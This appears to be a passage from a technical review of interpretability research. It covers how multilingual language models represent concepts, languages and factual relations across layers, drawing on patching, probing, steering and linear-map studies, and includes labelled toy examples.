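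The advantage of English steering vectors is evidence against a strictly neutral space, in which vectors from all languages should work equally well, but it does not establish that the models translate into English. The vectors for one topic in different languages had fairly high cosine similarity, especially in the early middle layers, and adding a language vector brought them closer still, so the languages share much of the topic direction. English vectors might also work better because they are cleaner. In Llama, the target words average 1.39 tokens in English but 2.03 in French and 2.12 in German, and a meaning spread over several tokens may be harder to capture. Schut and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues had found English steering only comparable to steering in the target language or slightly better. A shared space tilted toward English would give English a small advantage.

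### Mixing two languages' states for one fact

Schut and colleagues then studied how models recall capital cities in English, German, Dutch and French. To find where each model retrieves the capital, they first added noise to the subject and restored one clean state at a time. The layers that mattered were similar in all four languages. This shows only that retrieval happens at a similar depth, since separate mechanisms could occupy the same layers.

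The interpolation test concerns the content of the states. It assumes that the state for a fact is the sum of an answer part and a language part:

*h*(capital of Canada) = *h*(Ottawa) + *h*(English)

*h*(hoofdstad van Canada) = *h*(Ottawa) + *h*(Dutch)

The researchers mixed the two states, giving the Dutch one a weight of *α* and the English one a weight of 1 − *α*. If the assumption is right, the mixture is

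*h*(Ottawa) + *α* *h*(Dutch) + (1 − *α*) *h*(English)

The answer part is the same for every *α*, so the model should keep giving the right capital while the language of its answer changes. The results roughly matched this prediction. Accuracy along the path was generally between the accuracies for the two languages, and only the output language changed. The models also tended to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues take as further evidence of an English-centred space.

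The test supports the idea that part of the answer's representation is shared across languages, but it faces the same objection as averaging a concept over languages. Two unrelated states that each lead to the right capital could still do so when mixed. The preference for English answers could reflect an English-centred representation of the fact, or only a tendency to produce English words when the instructions about which language to use are mixed.

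Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their results with those of Wendler and colleagues. A model may hold several representations of a concept and use only some of them when it generates text. The tasks also differ, because a translation prompt has one correct next word, while an open-ended prompt allows many.

### How the inner language depends on the probe

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares three methods to test whether they find the same inner language in the same states. The comparison covers up to 12 models, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages.

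The first method was the ordinary logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which adds a small correction at each layer, trained to predict the model's final state. The third fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's states at each layer and identifies which language's distribution a new state most resembles, without using output words.

On word translation between languages other than English, the logit lens showed the familiar pattern of considerable probability on English words in Llama 2 7B. This probability was lower in Aya 23 8B and lower still in Apertus 8B, whose training was highly multilingual. The methods gave different results on 882 questions in ten non-English languages. The researchers generated short continuations from the middle-layer states through each lens and identified their language with a separate classifier. The plain logit lens produced much more English than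 the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the clouds was widest in the third quarter of the layers of models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

In Aya, the clouds still assigned many states to English for a stretch of layers, while in Apertus the states that left the question's language resembled languages other than English. As OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B were trained from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens, agreement between the clouds and the logit lens on the main language stayed low.

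Each method is biased. The logit lens favours words whose output vectors happen to match middle-layer states, as in the toy example. The tuned lens is trained to approximate the final state, so it may show the output language too early. The clouds are built from states labelled by input language, so they will tend to indicate that language if any trace of it remains. Bayazit and colleagues have no independent record of the true inner language and do not choose between the methods. Given their results, an English reading from the logit lens alone no longer supports the claim that a model translates into English. The steering results are unaffected because they depend on what the model produced.

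### When English arrives

Patching can test the translation claim more directly. If the model expressed content as English words, the English signal and the content should appear in a state at the same layer. In Qian and Scherrer's last-token patches on Gemma 3 4B, the English signal appeared just before the content, which followed at layer 17. Switching the output to English did not require a donor state from any individual sentence. It was enough to patch in the average donor state of all sentences, or to add a single direction, the average difference between successful and failing prompts, to the state for every sentence. With either method, the match with the English reference translation rose from about 6 points out of 100 at layer 15 to about 30 at layer 16.

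A reading-comprehension test located content at the same layer, layer 17. The model chose among four options, and the patch copied its state from a language in which it had answered correctly into one in which it had not. Accuracy was 22% with a patch at layer 16 and 71% with one at layer 17. States patched in from unrelated questions never did better than about chance. The answer is a letter, so the information that arrives at layer 17 need not be an English word.

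Qian and Scherrer call the earlier signal a default to English. Their evidence for that name is weaker than their evidence for the order, because the donor prompts behind the result were requests for an English translation. The patch shows that a request for English takes effect early, but not that a request for Swedish passes through an English stage. It also concerns only the last token, and content at earlier positions could already have an English form. Still, a separate English direction might explain some logit-lens readings, since it could raise the scores of English words without turning the content into English.

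The researchers also could not break that direction into simpler parts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses each state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and selected three to seven directions per layer that clearly related to the languages. When they changed these directions, at most 5% of outputs were in English, compared with 76–97% when they patched the whole state. For Norwegian and Swedish, which are closely related, a few dictionary directions did describe the difference well. But changing those directions did not often change the output language, and neither did patching the whole state at that layer. A language signal can therefore be easy to read in a state at one layer without controlling the output from that layer.

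### A language signal beside a shared concept

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that the input language can be identified from the states of Llama 3.2 1B at every layer, which suggests that the middle layers do not hold only neutral concepts. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, averaged the states of each sentence's tokens, and computed a central point for each language. At layers 1, 8 and 16 of the model's 16 layers, 98–99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language. They then trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages, using 5,000 sentences for each. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and at least 0.88 at every layer.

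The signal depends on context as well as spelling. Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". When an unambiguous Portuguese sentence came first, the ambiguous sentence's states moved towards the Portuguese centre, although its words had not changed. The movement was smallest in the first and last layers.

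These results rule out a middle layer from which all trace of language has disappeared. They do not rule out shared concepts, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge. A state can contain both:

| | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| BOOK | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, −3) |
| LEMON | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1, −3) |

The French state for BOOK is 6 units from the Portuguese state for BOOK but only about 1.4 from the French state for LEMON. Every state is closest to the centre of its own language, so a classifier could always identify the language. But the first two numbers in each state, which encode the concept, are the same in both languages, so a later layer that uses only those numbers will produce the same output for both BOOK states.

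A language signal is also likely to persist in the residual stream, because traces of the original French or Portuguese tokens remain there unless some layer cancels them. Keeping these traces is useful because the model usually has to answer in the language of the question.

The signal would count against sharing if the concept part itself changed with the language. One can write this as an extra term:

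state(BOOK, French) = *c*(BOOK) + *l*(French) + *i*(BOOK, French)

A language classifier can succeed using *l* alone. Sharing fails to the extent that *i* is large and the later layers depend on it. In that case, a probe trained to distinguish BOOK from LEMON in French would fail in Portuguese even after each language's average state was subtracted, and a Portuguese donor state would work worse in a French prompt than a French donor state would. The patching results for common nouns suggest that *i* is small or that the model can work without it. The results for rare words are weaker, so *i* could be larger for them.

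Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, give some evidence that language occupies directions of its own. They studied 28 contrasts between pairs of eight European languages in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each contrast, such as English to French, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words. After rescaling the space to remove general correlations between words, they found that contrasts with no language in common were mostly close to perpendicular. They also found that the male-to-female contrast, which is unrelated to language, did not separate French from Spanish text. Near-perpendicular directions are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so the exceptions are the informative result, and they followed how closely the languages are related. The study covers only the vectors at the models' output,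 including those for individual words, so it does not show that the middle layers are arranged the same way.

### Neurons that move states in and out

If states start in regions specific to a language, converge and then separate again, some components must move them. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for these components in the MLP layers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation:

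MLP output = *α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + …

The researchers scored each neuron by how much its contribution, *αᵢvᵢ*, moved a sentence's state towards a target. For layers 1–20, the target was the centre of the shared space, which they estimated by averaging the states of English sentences and their translations. For layers 21–32, it was the centre of the output language. This gave them a set of inbound neurons and a set of outbound neurons for each of Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

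In Llama 3, disabling the top 1,000 inbound neurons, 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced how much more similar translations were than mismatched sentences. Disabling 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Inbound neurons overlapped more between languages than outbound ones. For Japanese and Dutch, the overlap (neurons in both sets as a share of those in either) was 39% for inbound neurons and 23% for outbound neurons. This fits the idea that languages enter a common space but need separate directions to leave it.

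Disabling inbound neurons also damaged the model's answers to factual questions. Tezuka and Inoue took questions on which Llama 3 had scored above 0.5 for word overlap with the correct answer:

| Language | Score before | Change without inbound neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
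| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

The neurons clearly matter, but the pattern across languages doesn't fit the hypothesis. Japanese and Korean states start far from English and have to move the farthest, while Dutch and Italian states are close to English from the first layers. Yet Dutch and Italian lost far more than Japanese and Korean. Some of the neurons may therefore help process the question more generally as well as move its state. The top 1,000 inbound neurons for Dutch and Italian overlapped by 75%, which is compatible with either role.

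The method also cannot show whether the shared space is neutral or English. Tezuka and Inoue assumed an English-centred space and used English in defining the target point, so a neuron that moves a Japanese state towards a neutral concept could receive the same score as one that moves it towards English.

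## How the relation and the language enter factual recall

Unlike a translation prompt, a factual prompt doesn't contain the concept that the model has to express. To complete "The capital of Portugal is", the model has to combine the subject, Portugal, with the relation, "capital of", to find the object, Lisbon. Researchers can use patching to test whether a relation taken from an English prompt also works on a subject in another language.

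### Recall in English models

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the standard account of this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), using about 1,200 English facts for each model that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" followed by "Apple". They describe three steps.

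The first step is subject enrichment, in which the early layers add many associations at the last token of the subject. For "Iron Man", the logit lens shows words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues took the 50 highest-scoring words at this position and measured the share that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose to nearly half in the later layers. Disabling ten consecutive early MLPs cut it by about 88%, while disabling the attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%.

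In the second step, information about the relation reaches the last token, followed by information about the subject. The researchers showed this with attention knockout, which prevents the last token from attending to chosen tokens over several consecutive layers. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, in earlier layers.

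The third step is extraction, in which attention moves the requested object from the enriched subject to the last token. For 68% of the facts in GPT-2, the top word in at least one attention layer's update to the last token was the model's final answer. The answer's average rank at the subject was about 1,000, so the heads were not just copying the most prominent word there.

On this account, the last-token state should at some point contain the relation without the subject. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested this in Mistral 7B with pairs of English prompts that differed in both subject and relation. They copied the last-token states from one prompt, the donor, into the other at every layer up to a chosen one. When the copying stopped in layers 9–17, the model applied the donor's relation to the receiving prompt's subject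 in 82–91% of cases, depending on which of ten relations they tested. When it stopped in layers 18–32, that share fell to 2–6%, and the model instead gave the donor's object in 87–98% of cases.

### The same steps in multilingual models

Fierro and colleagues asked whether this account holds in multilingual models and where the language of the question affects recall. Two of their models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), are decoder-only, so they predict each token from the text before it, as GPT-2 does. The third, mT5-xl (3.7 billion), has an encoder that reads a whole sentence with a gap in it and a decoder that writes the missing words.

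The facts come from mParaRel, a dataset that combines facts from Wikidata with several phrasings of each relation. The researchers tested English and ten other languages: Spanish, Vietnamese, Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian, Japanese, Korean, Hebrew, Persian and Arabic. They kept a fact if the model gave the right object for at least one phrasing. This left 2,332 English facts for EuroLLM but only 31 Persian ones. They excluded Japanese, Hebrew and Persian from the main analyses of EuroLLM and XGLM, and also excluded Korean for XGLM. For mT5 they kept all ten languages, which had from 358 facts (Japanese) to 1,192 (Spanish).

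They first used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Schut and colleagues also applied to capital cities. Restoring the MLPs at the last subject token recovered much of the answer in EuroLLM and mT5, as in GPT-2. XGLM did not show this effect, even in English. In later layers, both attention and MLPs at the last token mattered in all three multilingual models, whereas attention dominated in GPT-2. The patterns were similar across languages, which again shows only that recall happens at a similar depth in each language.

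In the knockout experiments, subject information reached the last token in the later layers, as it does in English models. The other words in the question mattered most in the early layers of XGLM but remained important to the end, while in EuroLLM and mT5 their importance peaked both early and late. These words express the relation but also indicate the language of the question, so blocking them cannot show when each kind of information reaches the last token.

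### Three kinds of prompt pair

To separate the relation from the language, Fierro and colleagues patched the last-token state from an English donor prompt into a receiving prompt, one layer at a time. They used three kinds of prompt pair, which differed in the feature the two prompts shared. The examples below follow theirs but use Italy and Portugal again, and the donor prompt is always "The capital of Italy is".

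| Shared feature | Receiving prompt | Possible outputs and what the patch carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Language | "The official language of Portugal is" | "Portuguese": nothing visible; "Lisbon": the relation; "Italian": the subject; "Rome": both, or the finished object |
| Relation | "La capital de Portugal es" | "Lisboa": nothing visible; "Lisbon": the output language; "Roma": the subject or object without the language; "Rome": the object and the language |
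| Subject | "El idioma oficial de Italia es" | "italiano": nothing visible; "Roma": the relation without the language; "Italian": the language without the relation; "Rome": both |

When both prompts ask for a capital, the output "Lisboa" cannot show whether the patched state already contains the relation. When both prompts are about Italy, the model may output "Roma" because it applied the donor's relation to "Italia" in the receiving prompt, or because the donor state already contained ROME without any indication of the output language.

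The shared-relation pairs can distinguish these explanations. If the donor state contained ROME but no output language, the output should be "Roma" for these pairs too. If the donor state contained only the relation, the output should remain "Lisboa".

### Relation, then language, then object

When both prompts were in English, patching at middle layers of the decoder-only models produced answers like "Lisbon", and patching at later layers produced answers like "Rome". The last-token state therefore contains the relation before it contains the object, as Wang and colleagues had found in Mistral. The answer changed to "Rome" at the layers where extraction peaked for English prompts. Fierro and colleagues argue that the model finds the object there rather than merely making it readable, because a state that already contained ROME would have produced "Rome" when patched in at an earlier layer.

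When the prompts shared a relation, the models often answered "Lisbon". Answers like "Roma" were rare, at most 7% of pairs in EuroLLM and 9% in XGLM for the languages kept. So the English state specifies the output language before it contains the object. Patches at somewhat earlier layers left the answer in the receiving language. They lowered the probability of the right answer only slightly in most languages and raised it in some, so the request for a capital formed from English words could work better than the one formed from the receiving prompt.

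With the subject in common, answers like "Roma" were frequent. Since the shared-relation pairs had shown that the object rarely arrives without its language, the likely explanation is that the patch carried over the relation alone. The model then applied capital-of to "Italia" and gave the answer in Spanish, although the request for a capital came from an English prompt. The results for EuroLLM were:

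| Receiving language | Correct facts | Shared relation: answers like "Lisbon" | Shared subject: answers like "Roma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,913 | 34% | 42% (150 of 360) |
| Vietnamese | 779 | 16% | 4% (4 of 102) |
| Turkish | 799 | 25% | 57% (58 of 102) |
| Russian | 1,680 | 63% | 62% (256 of 415) |
| Ukrainian | 1,244 | 63% | 66% (229 of 347) |
| Korean | 308 | 76% | 71% (70 of 98) |
| Arabic | 1,790 | 66% | 53% (206 of 390) |

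In XGLM, answers like "Lisbon" made up 16–51% of the shared-relation pairs, and answers like "Roma" made up 9–65% of the shared-subject pairs. Vietnamese had the lowest share of answers like "Roma" in both models. EuroLLM's training data did not include Vietnamese, which might explain its result, but XGLM's did, and XGLM answered 40% of the Vietnamese questions correctly.

Percentages well below 100 are not by themselves evidence of separate relations, because the patch replaces only one state at one layer. In the layers that follow, the last token can still attend to "El idioma oficial" in the receiving prompt. The knockout results suggest that it does, since the non-subject words still mattered in later layers.

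The decoder-only models thus encode the relation first, then the output language, and then the object. Fierro and colleagues describe the last-token state just before extraction as a function vector, meaning a state that makes the model perform a particular task, here "give the capital, in English". When this state is inserted into another prompt, the model applies the request to that prompt's subject. They conclude that the model represents subjects and relations largely independently of language, and that extraction is language-specific because the request already includes the output language.

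*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) reports a compatible result for questions that chain two facts. Patching a late MLP output from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another lowered the score of the correct answer in the second language. The paper attributes this to a factual representation already aligned with the first language's output. Because the patch is late, the result provides little evidence about the relation.

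### Why mT5 does not show the separation

In pairs with the same subject, mT5 gave answers like "Roma" at most 6% of the time in any language. Answers like "Italian", which carry over the language without the relation, were more common, at 8–26%. The other two kinds of pair show why neither was frequent. The relation was present in the last-token state at layers 15–21, and the output language arrived at around layers 15–19, so few layers have one without the other.

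Fierro and colleagues attribute the difference to the architecture. mT5's encoder finishes processing the sentence before the decoder begins, and every decoder layer reads the same encoder states, so there is no advantage in collecting the relation first and the language later. In a decoder-only model, the states of the earlier tokens change from layer to layer, so the model can learn to pass each piece of information to the last token at the layer where it is clearest.

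mT5 may still represent the capital-of relation the same way across languages. The relation and the language could occupy independent directions in the state even if they arrive together, and patching the whole state would then carry over both. Fierro and colleagues leave open whether the two are entangled.

### How this compares with translation

In the translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues, the output language reached the last-token state before the concept (BOOK). In factual recall, the output language also arrives before the content of the answer, which is the object (ROME). The two results therefore agree more than Dumas and colleagues suggest when they describe the order in factual recall as the opposite of theirs. Factual recall has an additional element, the relation, which arrives before the language.

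The instruction to translate is the nearest equivalent of the relation in a translation prompt. In a request to translate into Italian, the output language is part of the task, so there may be no stage at which the model has determined the task but not the language. In a factual question, by contrast, "capital-of" and "answer in Spanish" are separate pieces of information. Fierro and colleagues interpret both results as a last-token state that first specifies a function and is then applied to the content.

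The prompts also differ in how they indicate the output language. A translation prompt names it, whereas the model has to infer it from the wording of "La capital de Portugal es". Since the models differ too, the two studies together cannot show whether the task alone explains the order.

### English as the only donor

Fierro and colleagues used English as the donor language in all their patching experiments, but English may be a special case. In Qian and Scherrer's translation experiments, the switch to English came before the content, while the switch to most other languages came later and was much less reliable. *Separating Syntax from Language* patched the average outputs of single attention heads in Aya Expanse and Llama, and also found that English behaved differently from other languages, whether it was the donor or the receiver.

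The finding that the model determines the output language before the object may therefore hold only for English. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found signs of a different order for Japanese in Llama 3.2 3B. When the model answered a Japanese question correctly, the logit lens ranked the English answer first, on average, at layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last layers. The lens is known to be biased toward English words, so this does not establish that the model had yet to determine the output language at layer 21.

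A better test would reverse the patch, with "La capital de Italia es" as the donor and "The capital of Portugal is" as the receiving prompt. The answer "Lisboa" would mean that the model determines the output language before the object in Spanish too, while "Rome" would mean that it determines the object first.

The direction of transfer also matters for the claim that the relation is shared. The experiments show that an English request can work on a Korean or Arabic prompt, but they do not show that a Korean request works on an English prompt. If the middle layers represent relations in a form that fits English best, an English donor would give the most favourable results.

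### The facts behind the patching results

Patching studies usually keep only the facts that a model completes correctly, because the experimenter needs to know what the unpatched answer would be. XGLM answered 44% of the English questions correctly, but only 18% of the Turkish and 5% of the Ukrainian ones. For most Turkish facts, the experiments therefore cannot show whether the model never formed the right relation or formed it and failed later.

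Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that the relation itself can be the problem. They checked whether the English word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top logit-lens word at the last token. At layer 16, it was the top word for 43% of English prompts but only 33% of prompts in the five other languages tested. This measure would miss a relation that the model represents in a form unlike any English word. Even so, the result suggests that looking only at questions the model answers correctly may overstate how reliably the relation reaches the last token.

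A correct answer also does not prove that the model recalled the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish. They examined the 1,209 facts used in earlier work on GPT-2, including that of Geva and colleagues, and judged that 510 probably allowed such shortcuts and that 365 were probably too obscure for GPT-2 to have memorised.

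Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of English prompts for exact recall, shortcuts and guesses in GPT-2 and two sizes of Llama 2. In causal tracing, exact recall depended on MLPs in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, while shortcuts and guesses depended on late MLPs at the last token.

Fierro and colleagues report that in decoder-only models, MLPs did much of the extraction for most languages, while attention dominated for English. They take this difference as a feature of multilingual recall. But their selection rule accepts a fact if a single phrasing gives the right answer, whereas Saynova and colleagues count an answer as confident only if it is among the top three for at least five phrasings. Lucky guesses are more likely to pass the looser rule, and they may make up a larger share of the correct answers in languages the model knows less well. Some of the late MLP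 activity could then reflect guessing rather than a different way of recalling facts. Running the patching experiments only on facts that the model gets right under several phrasings would help settle this.

The number of prompt pairs can also make the evidence look broader than it is. For Korean, EuroLLM's 76% comes from 991 pairs, but the model recalled only 308 Korean facts correctly, so the same facts must occur in several pairs. There are fewer shared-subject pairs because each requires the model to recall two facts about the same subject in different languages. Of XGLM's 35 such pairs for Ukrainian, six gave an answer like "Roma" and six gave one like "Italian", which is too few to establish any order. EuroLLM's figures for Russian and Arabic are much firmer because they rest on hundreds of pairs.

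### Specifying a relation and computing it

The patched state specifies which relation to apply, but the relation operator itself runs in the layers after the patch. A model could represent a request for the capital identically in all languages and still use different heads and neurons to find the capital in each.

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, found a similar split between request and retrieval within single models. In most of their tasks, the prompt contains the answer, such as the city where a short story takes place. When they patched the last token's middle-layer state from one prompt into a second, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. Across 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, the patched model kept at least 70% of the normal probability of the right answer in 98 of 106 model-task combinations.

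Despite this consistency, the heads that retrieved the city in Pythia 2.8B depended on which city it was. For example, one head contributed when the story was set in Cusco but had little effect for other cities. The same request can therefore start different computations depending on the input. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that English factual recall is also spread across many heads. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2, a head's own weights linked the subject to its object, and 150 heads had such links.

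The evidence about the subject is also indirect. Fierro and colleagues did not patch the subject itself. They infer that its representation is largely independent of language because an English request can extract an object from a subject in another language. This result requires the Korean state for PORTUGAL to be compatible with an English request, but the Korean state could still differ from the English one. One could compare the two by patching the Korean state into English questions about Portugal's capital, currency and official language, and checking whether the model answers them as well as it does with the English state.

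## Whether one linear map can serve a relation in several languages

Patching can show that a request formed from English words works on a Korean or Arabic subject, but not what the model computes after that. For some relations, a single matrix and an offset approximate that computation well. If the same matrix and offset mapped "Greece" to its capital in English and "Grecia" to its capital in Spanish, the model would have something close to a single capital-of operator.

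### The linear relational map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, fitted such maps to English prompts in GPT-J. The input is the subject state *s*, which they take from a middle layer at the subject's last token. The output is the object state *o*, the last-token state after the final layer, from which the model predicts the first token of the object. The linear relational map is

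*o* ≈ *βWs* + *b*

*W* is a matrix and *b* is the offset. The number *β* corrects for the fact that the estimated *W* is usually too small.

The matrix comes from derivatives. For one subject, say Greece, the researchers compute how much each number in the object state changes when each number in the subject state changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian, *J*. If *F* is the model's own computation and *s*₀ is the state for Greece, then for states near *s*₀

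*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀) = *Js* + [*F*(*s*₀) − *Js*₀]

The part in brackets does not depend on *s*, so it acts as an offset. Hernandez and colleagues averaged *J* and the bracketed part over eight subjects to get *W* and *b*. The resulting map works for other subjects only if the model processes them all in nearly the same way.

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which a relation's linear map and the full model rank the same token first. It measures agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right, although the tests included only facts that GPT-J answered correctly. Almost half of the 47 relations had a faithfulness above 60%. Capital-of scored 84–87%, depending on which of four English wordings was used, but the dataset has only 24 countries, and eight of them are used to fit the map. For a company's chief executive, no linear method exceeded 6%, even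 though GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The question of whether languages can share a linear map therefore arises only for some relations.

Even identical maps could come from different attention heads in the two languages.

### Four ways two maps could be related

Suppose that *W* and *b* are the English map for capital-of, with *β* included in *W*. The Spanish map could be related to it in four ways:

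| Relationship | Spanish matrix | Spanish offset | Spanish subject states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | *W* | *b* | the same as the English ones |
| Same matrix, different offset | *W* | *b* − *Wd* | English states plus a constant *d* |
| Equal after a change of coordinates | *WA*⁻¹ | *b* | English states multiplied by a matrix *A* |
| Unrelated | any | any | no common rule |

The second row follows from applying the English map to a shifted state:

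*W*(*s* + *d*) + *b* = (*Ws* + *b*) + *Wd*

The output is wrong by *Wd* for every country, so subtracting *Wd* from the offset corrects all the outputs. Schut and colleagues made the same additive assumption when they mixed English and Dutch states.

In the third row, the Spanish state is *s*′ = *As*, so the English state is *s* = *A*⁻¹*s*′. Substituting this into the English map gives

*Ws* + *b* = *WA*⁻¹*s*′ + *b*

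The error now differs from country to country, so no change of offset can remove it.

Both derivations treat the object state as the same in the two languages, but the model has to produce "Athens" in one and "Atenas" in the other. If the two object states differ by a constant *e*, the Spanish offset in the second row becomes *b* − *Wd* + *e*. The English map would then work on Spanish subjects without correction only if *Wd* equals *e*. Otherwise it might still produce the name of the right city, but in the wrong language.

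A change of coordinates can also be found after the fact for any two invertible matrices *W* and *W*′, even if they belong to unrelated relations, because *A* = *W*′⁻¹*W* always turns *W*′ into *W*. The third relationship is therefore a substantive claim only if *A* comes from other data, such as the states of ordinary nouns and their translations, and if the same *A* also relates the English and Spanish maps for currency and official language.

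Research on word vectors offers a precedent for this kind of claim. *Unsupervised Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2018) cites earlier findings that translation between two languages' word vectors works better when the matrix is orthogonal, meaning it can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. Requiring *A* to be orthogonal would make the hypothesis much stricter, because *W* and *WA*⁻¹ would then have to stretch vectors by the same set of amounts. *Neural Cross-Lingual Relation Extraction Based on Bilingual Word Embedding Mapping* (2019) multiplied another language's word vectors by a fitted matrix to bring them into the English space, then applied an English relation classifier without retraining it. However, this classifier identifies the relation expressed in a sentence rather than recalling a fact.

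### An example in two dimensions

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a state has two numbers, and that the model answers ATHENS if the first number of the object state is larger and ROME if the second is. The English map is

*W* = [2, −1; −1, 2], *b* = (1, 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. For Greece, with state (2, 1), the matrix gives (2×2 − 1×1, −1×2 + 2×1) = (3, 0), and the offset makes it (4, 1), so the answer is ATHENS.

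| | Greece | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| English state | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| English map | (4, 1), ATHENS | (1, 4), ROME |
| **Spanish states shifted by *d* = (0, 2)** | (2, 3) | (1, 4) |
| English map | (2, 5), ROME | (−1, 8), ROME |
| English matrix, offset (3, −3) | (4, 1), ATHENS | (1, 4), ROME |
| **Spanish states with the two numbers swapped** | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| English map | (1, 4), ROME | (4, 1), ATHENS |
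| Matrix [−1, 2; 2, −1], offset (1, 1) | (4, 1), ATHENS | (1, 4), ROME |

In the shifted case, *Wd* is (−2, 4), which pushes every answer towards ROME. Subtracting it from the offset gives (3, −3) and makes both capitals correct again. In the swapped case, the English map gives each country the other's capital. An offset that favoured ATHENS enough to correct Greece would leave Italy wrong, so the matrix has to change. Swapping its columns, which is the same as multiplying it by *A*⁻¹, corrects both answers.

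The example also shows why a researcher must test *A* on new words. With two countries and two dimensions, some matrix will nearly always fit. The same is true of 24 countries in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Maps fitted in several languages

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) compared the full linear map, a matrix plus an offset, with its parts. On 14 English relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, GPT-J's full maps reached 95% faithfulness and the matrix alone reached 90%. On the other relations, which concerned meanings and facts, the figures were 61% and 40%.

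They then tested two relations in Llama 7B, a noun's plural and an object's colour, in eight languages including Czech and Turkish. They report average scores for German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. For plurals, the full map scored 68% and the matrix alone scored 56%. For colours, the full map scored 70%, the matrix alone scored 19%, and adding an offset to the unchanged subject state scored 45%.

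Xia and Kalita evidently built these maps separately for each language. They wrote templates for the relations in each language and followed their English procedure, which builds a map from eight examples and tests it on the remaining pairs. They do not report applying a German map to Portuguese nouns. The result shows that the plural is roughly linear in several languages, including Hungarian, which forms words very differently from German, but not that the languages share one map. Scoring only the first token may also overstate the accuracy of the plural maps, because a noun and its plural often begin with the same token.

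In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, in English, Italian, Spanish or Chinese, which of 20 languages a sentence was in. They then trained a linear probe on the model's hidden state for the sentence alone to predict its answers. At layer 16 of Llama, the probe's agreement with the model (F1 score) was 0.98 for questions in English, 0.90 for Italian, 0.95 for Spanish and 0.97 for Chinese. Gemma's scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.65.

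Here too, each question language had its own probe. High scores in Llama are also unsurprising, because the sentence states were the same in every condition and the model could identify the languages well. Four probes trained to give the same correct answers from the same states would probably all succeed, regardless of how the model represented the question.

Another probe by Valer and colleagues comes closer to a common map. They trained it on sentences in Arabic, German, English, Italian and Bulgarian to predict whether Llama would classify each one as fact or opinion. Its F1 score against Llama's answers was 0.88, compared with 0.47 for a probe trained on shuffled states. One linear readout can therefore approximate the model's answers across five languages. But Llama did no better at this task than always choosing the more common answer. Also, because the probe was trained on all five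 languages, it could have gained accuracy just by recognising the language if, for example, Llama classified Arabic sentences as opinions more often than German ones.

No published study appears to have fitted a relational map in one language and applied it to subjects in another. Zhou and colleagues moved states between separately trained models, but the receiving model still did the computation.

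### Shared subjects or a shared operator

Even if a linear map worked across languages, that would not settle whether the languages share the operator. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that how well a linear map works depends heavily on what the subject state already contains. In OLMo 3 7B, the map's output matched the model's 87.5% of the time for capital-of, but only 7.5% of the time for a person's father. They asked whether they could predict such differences without any information about the relation.

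They built a readout from the prompt "{} is known for", filling the gap with a country, a person or another named entity. As in a relational map, they averaged derivatives over several subjects of the same type and applied them to the state of a new subject. The readout ranks the words the model associates with that subject. For each of 28 relations, they recorded how highly the readout ranked the model's own answers. This score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relational maps, although the readout never used the relation or its objects. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out one type of subject at a time, so it did not depend on people or countries alone.

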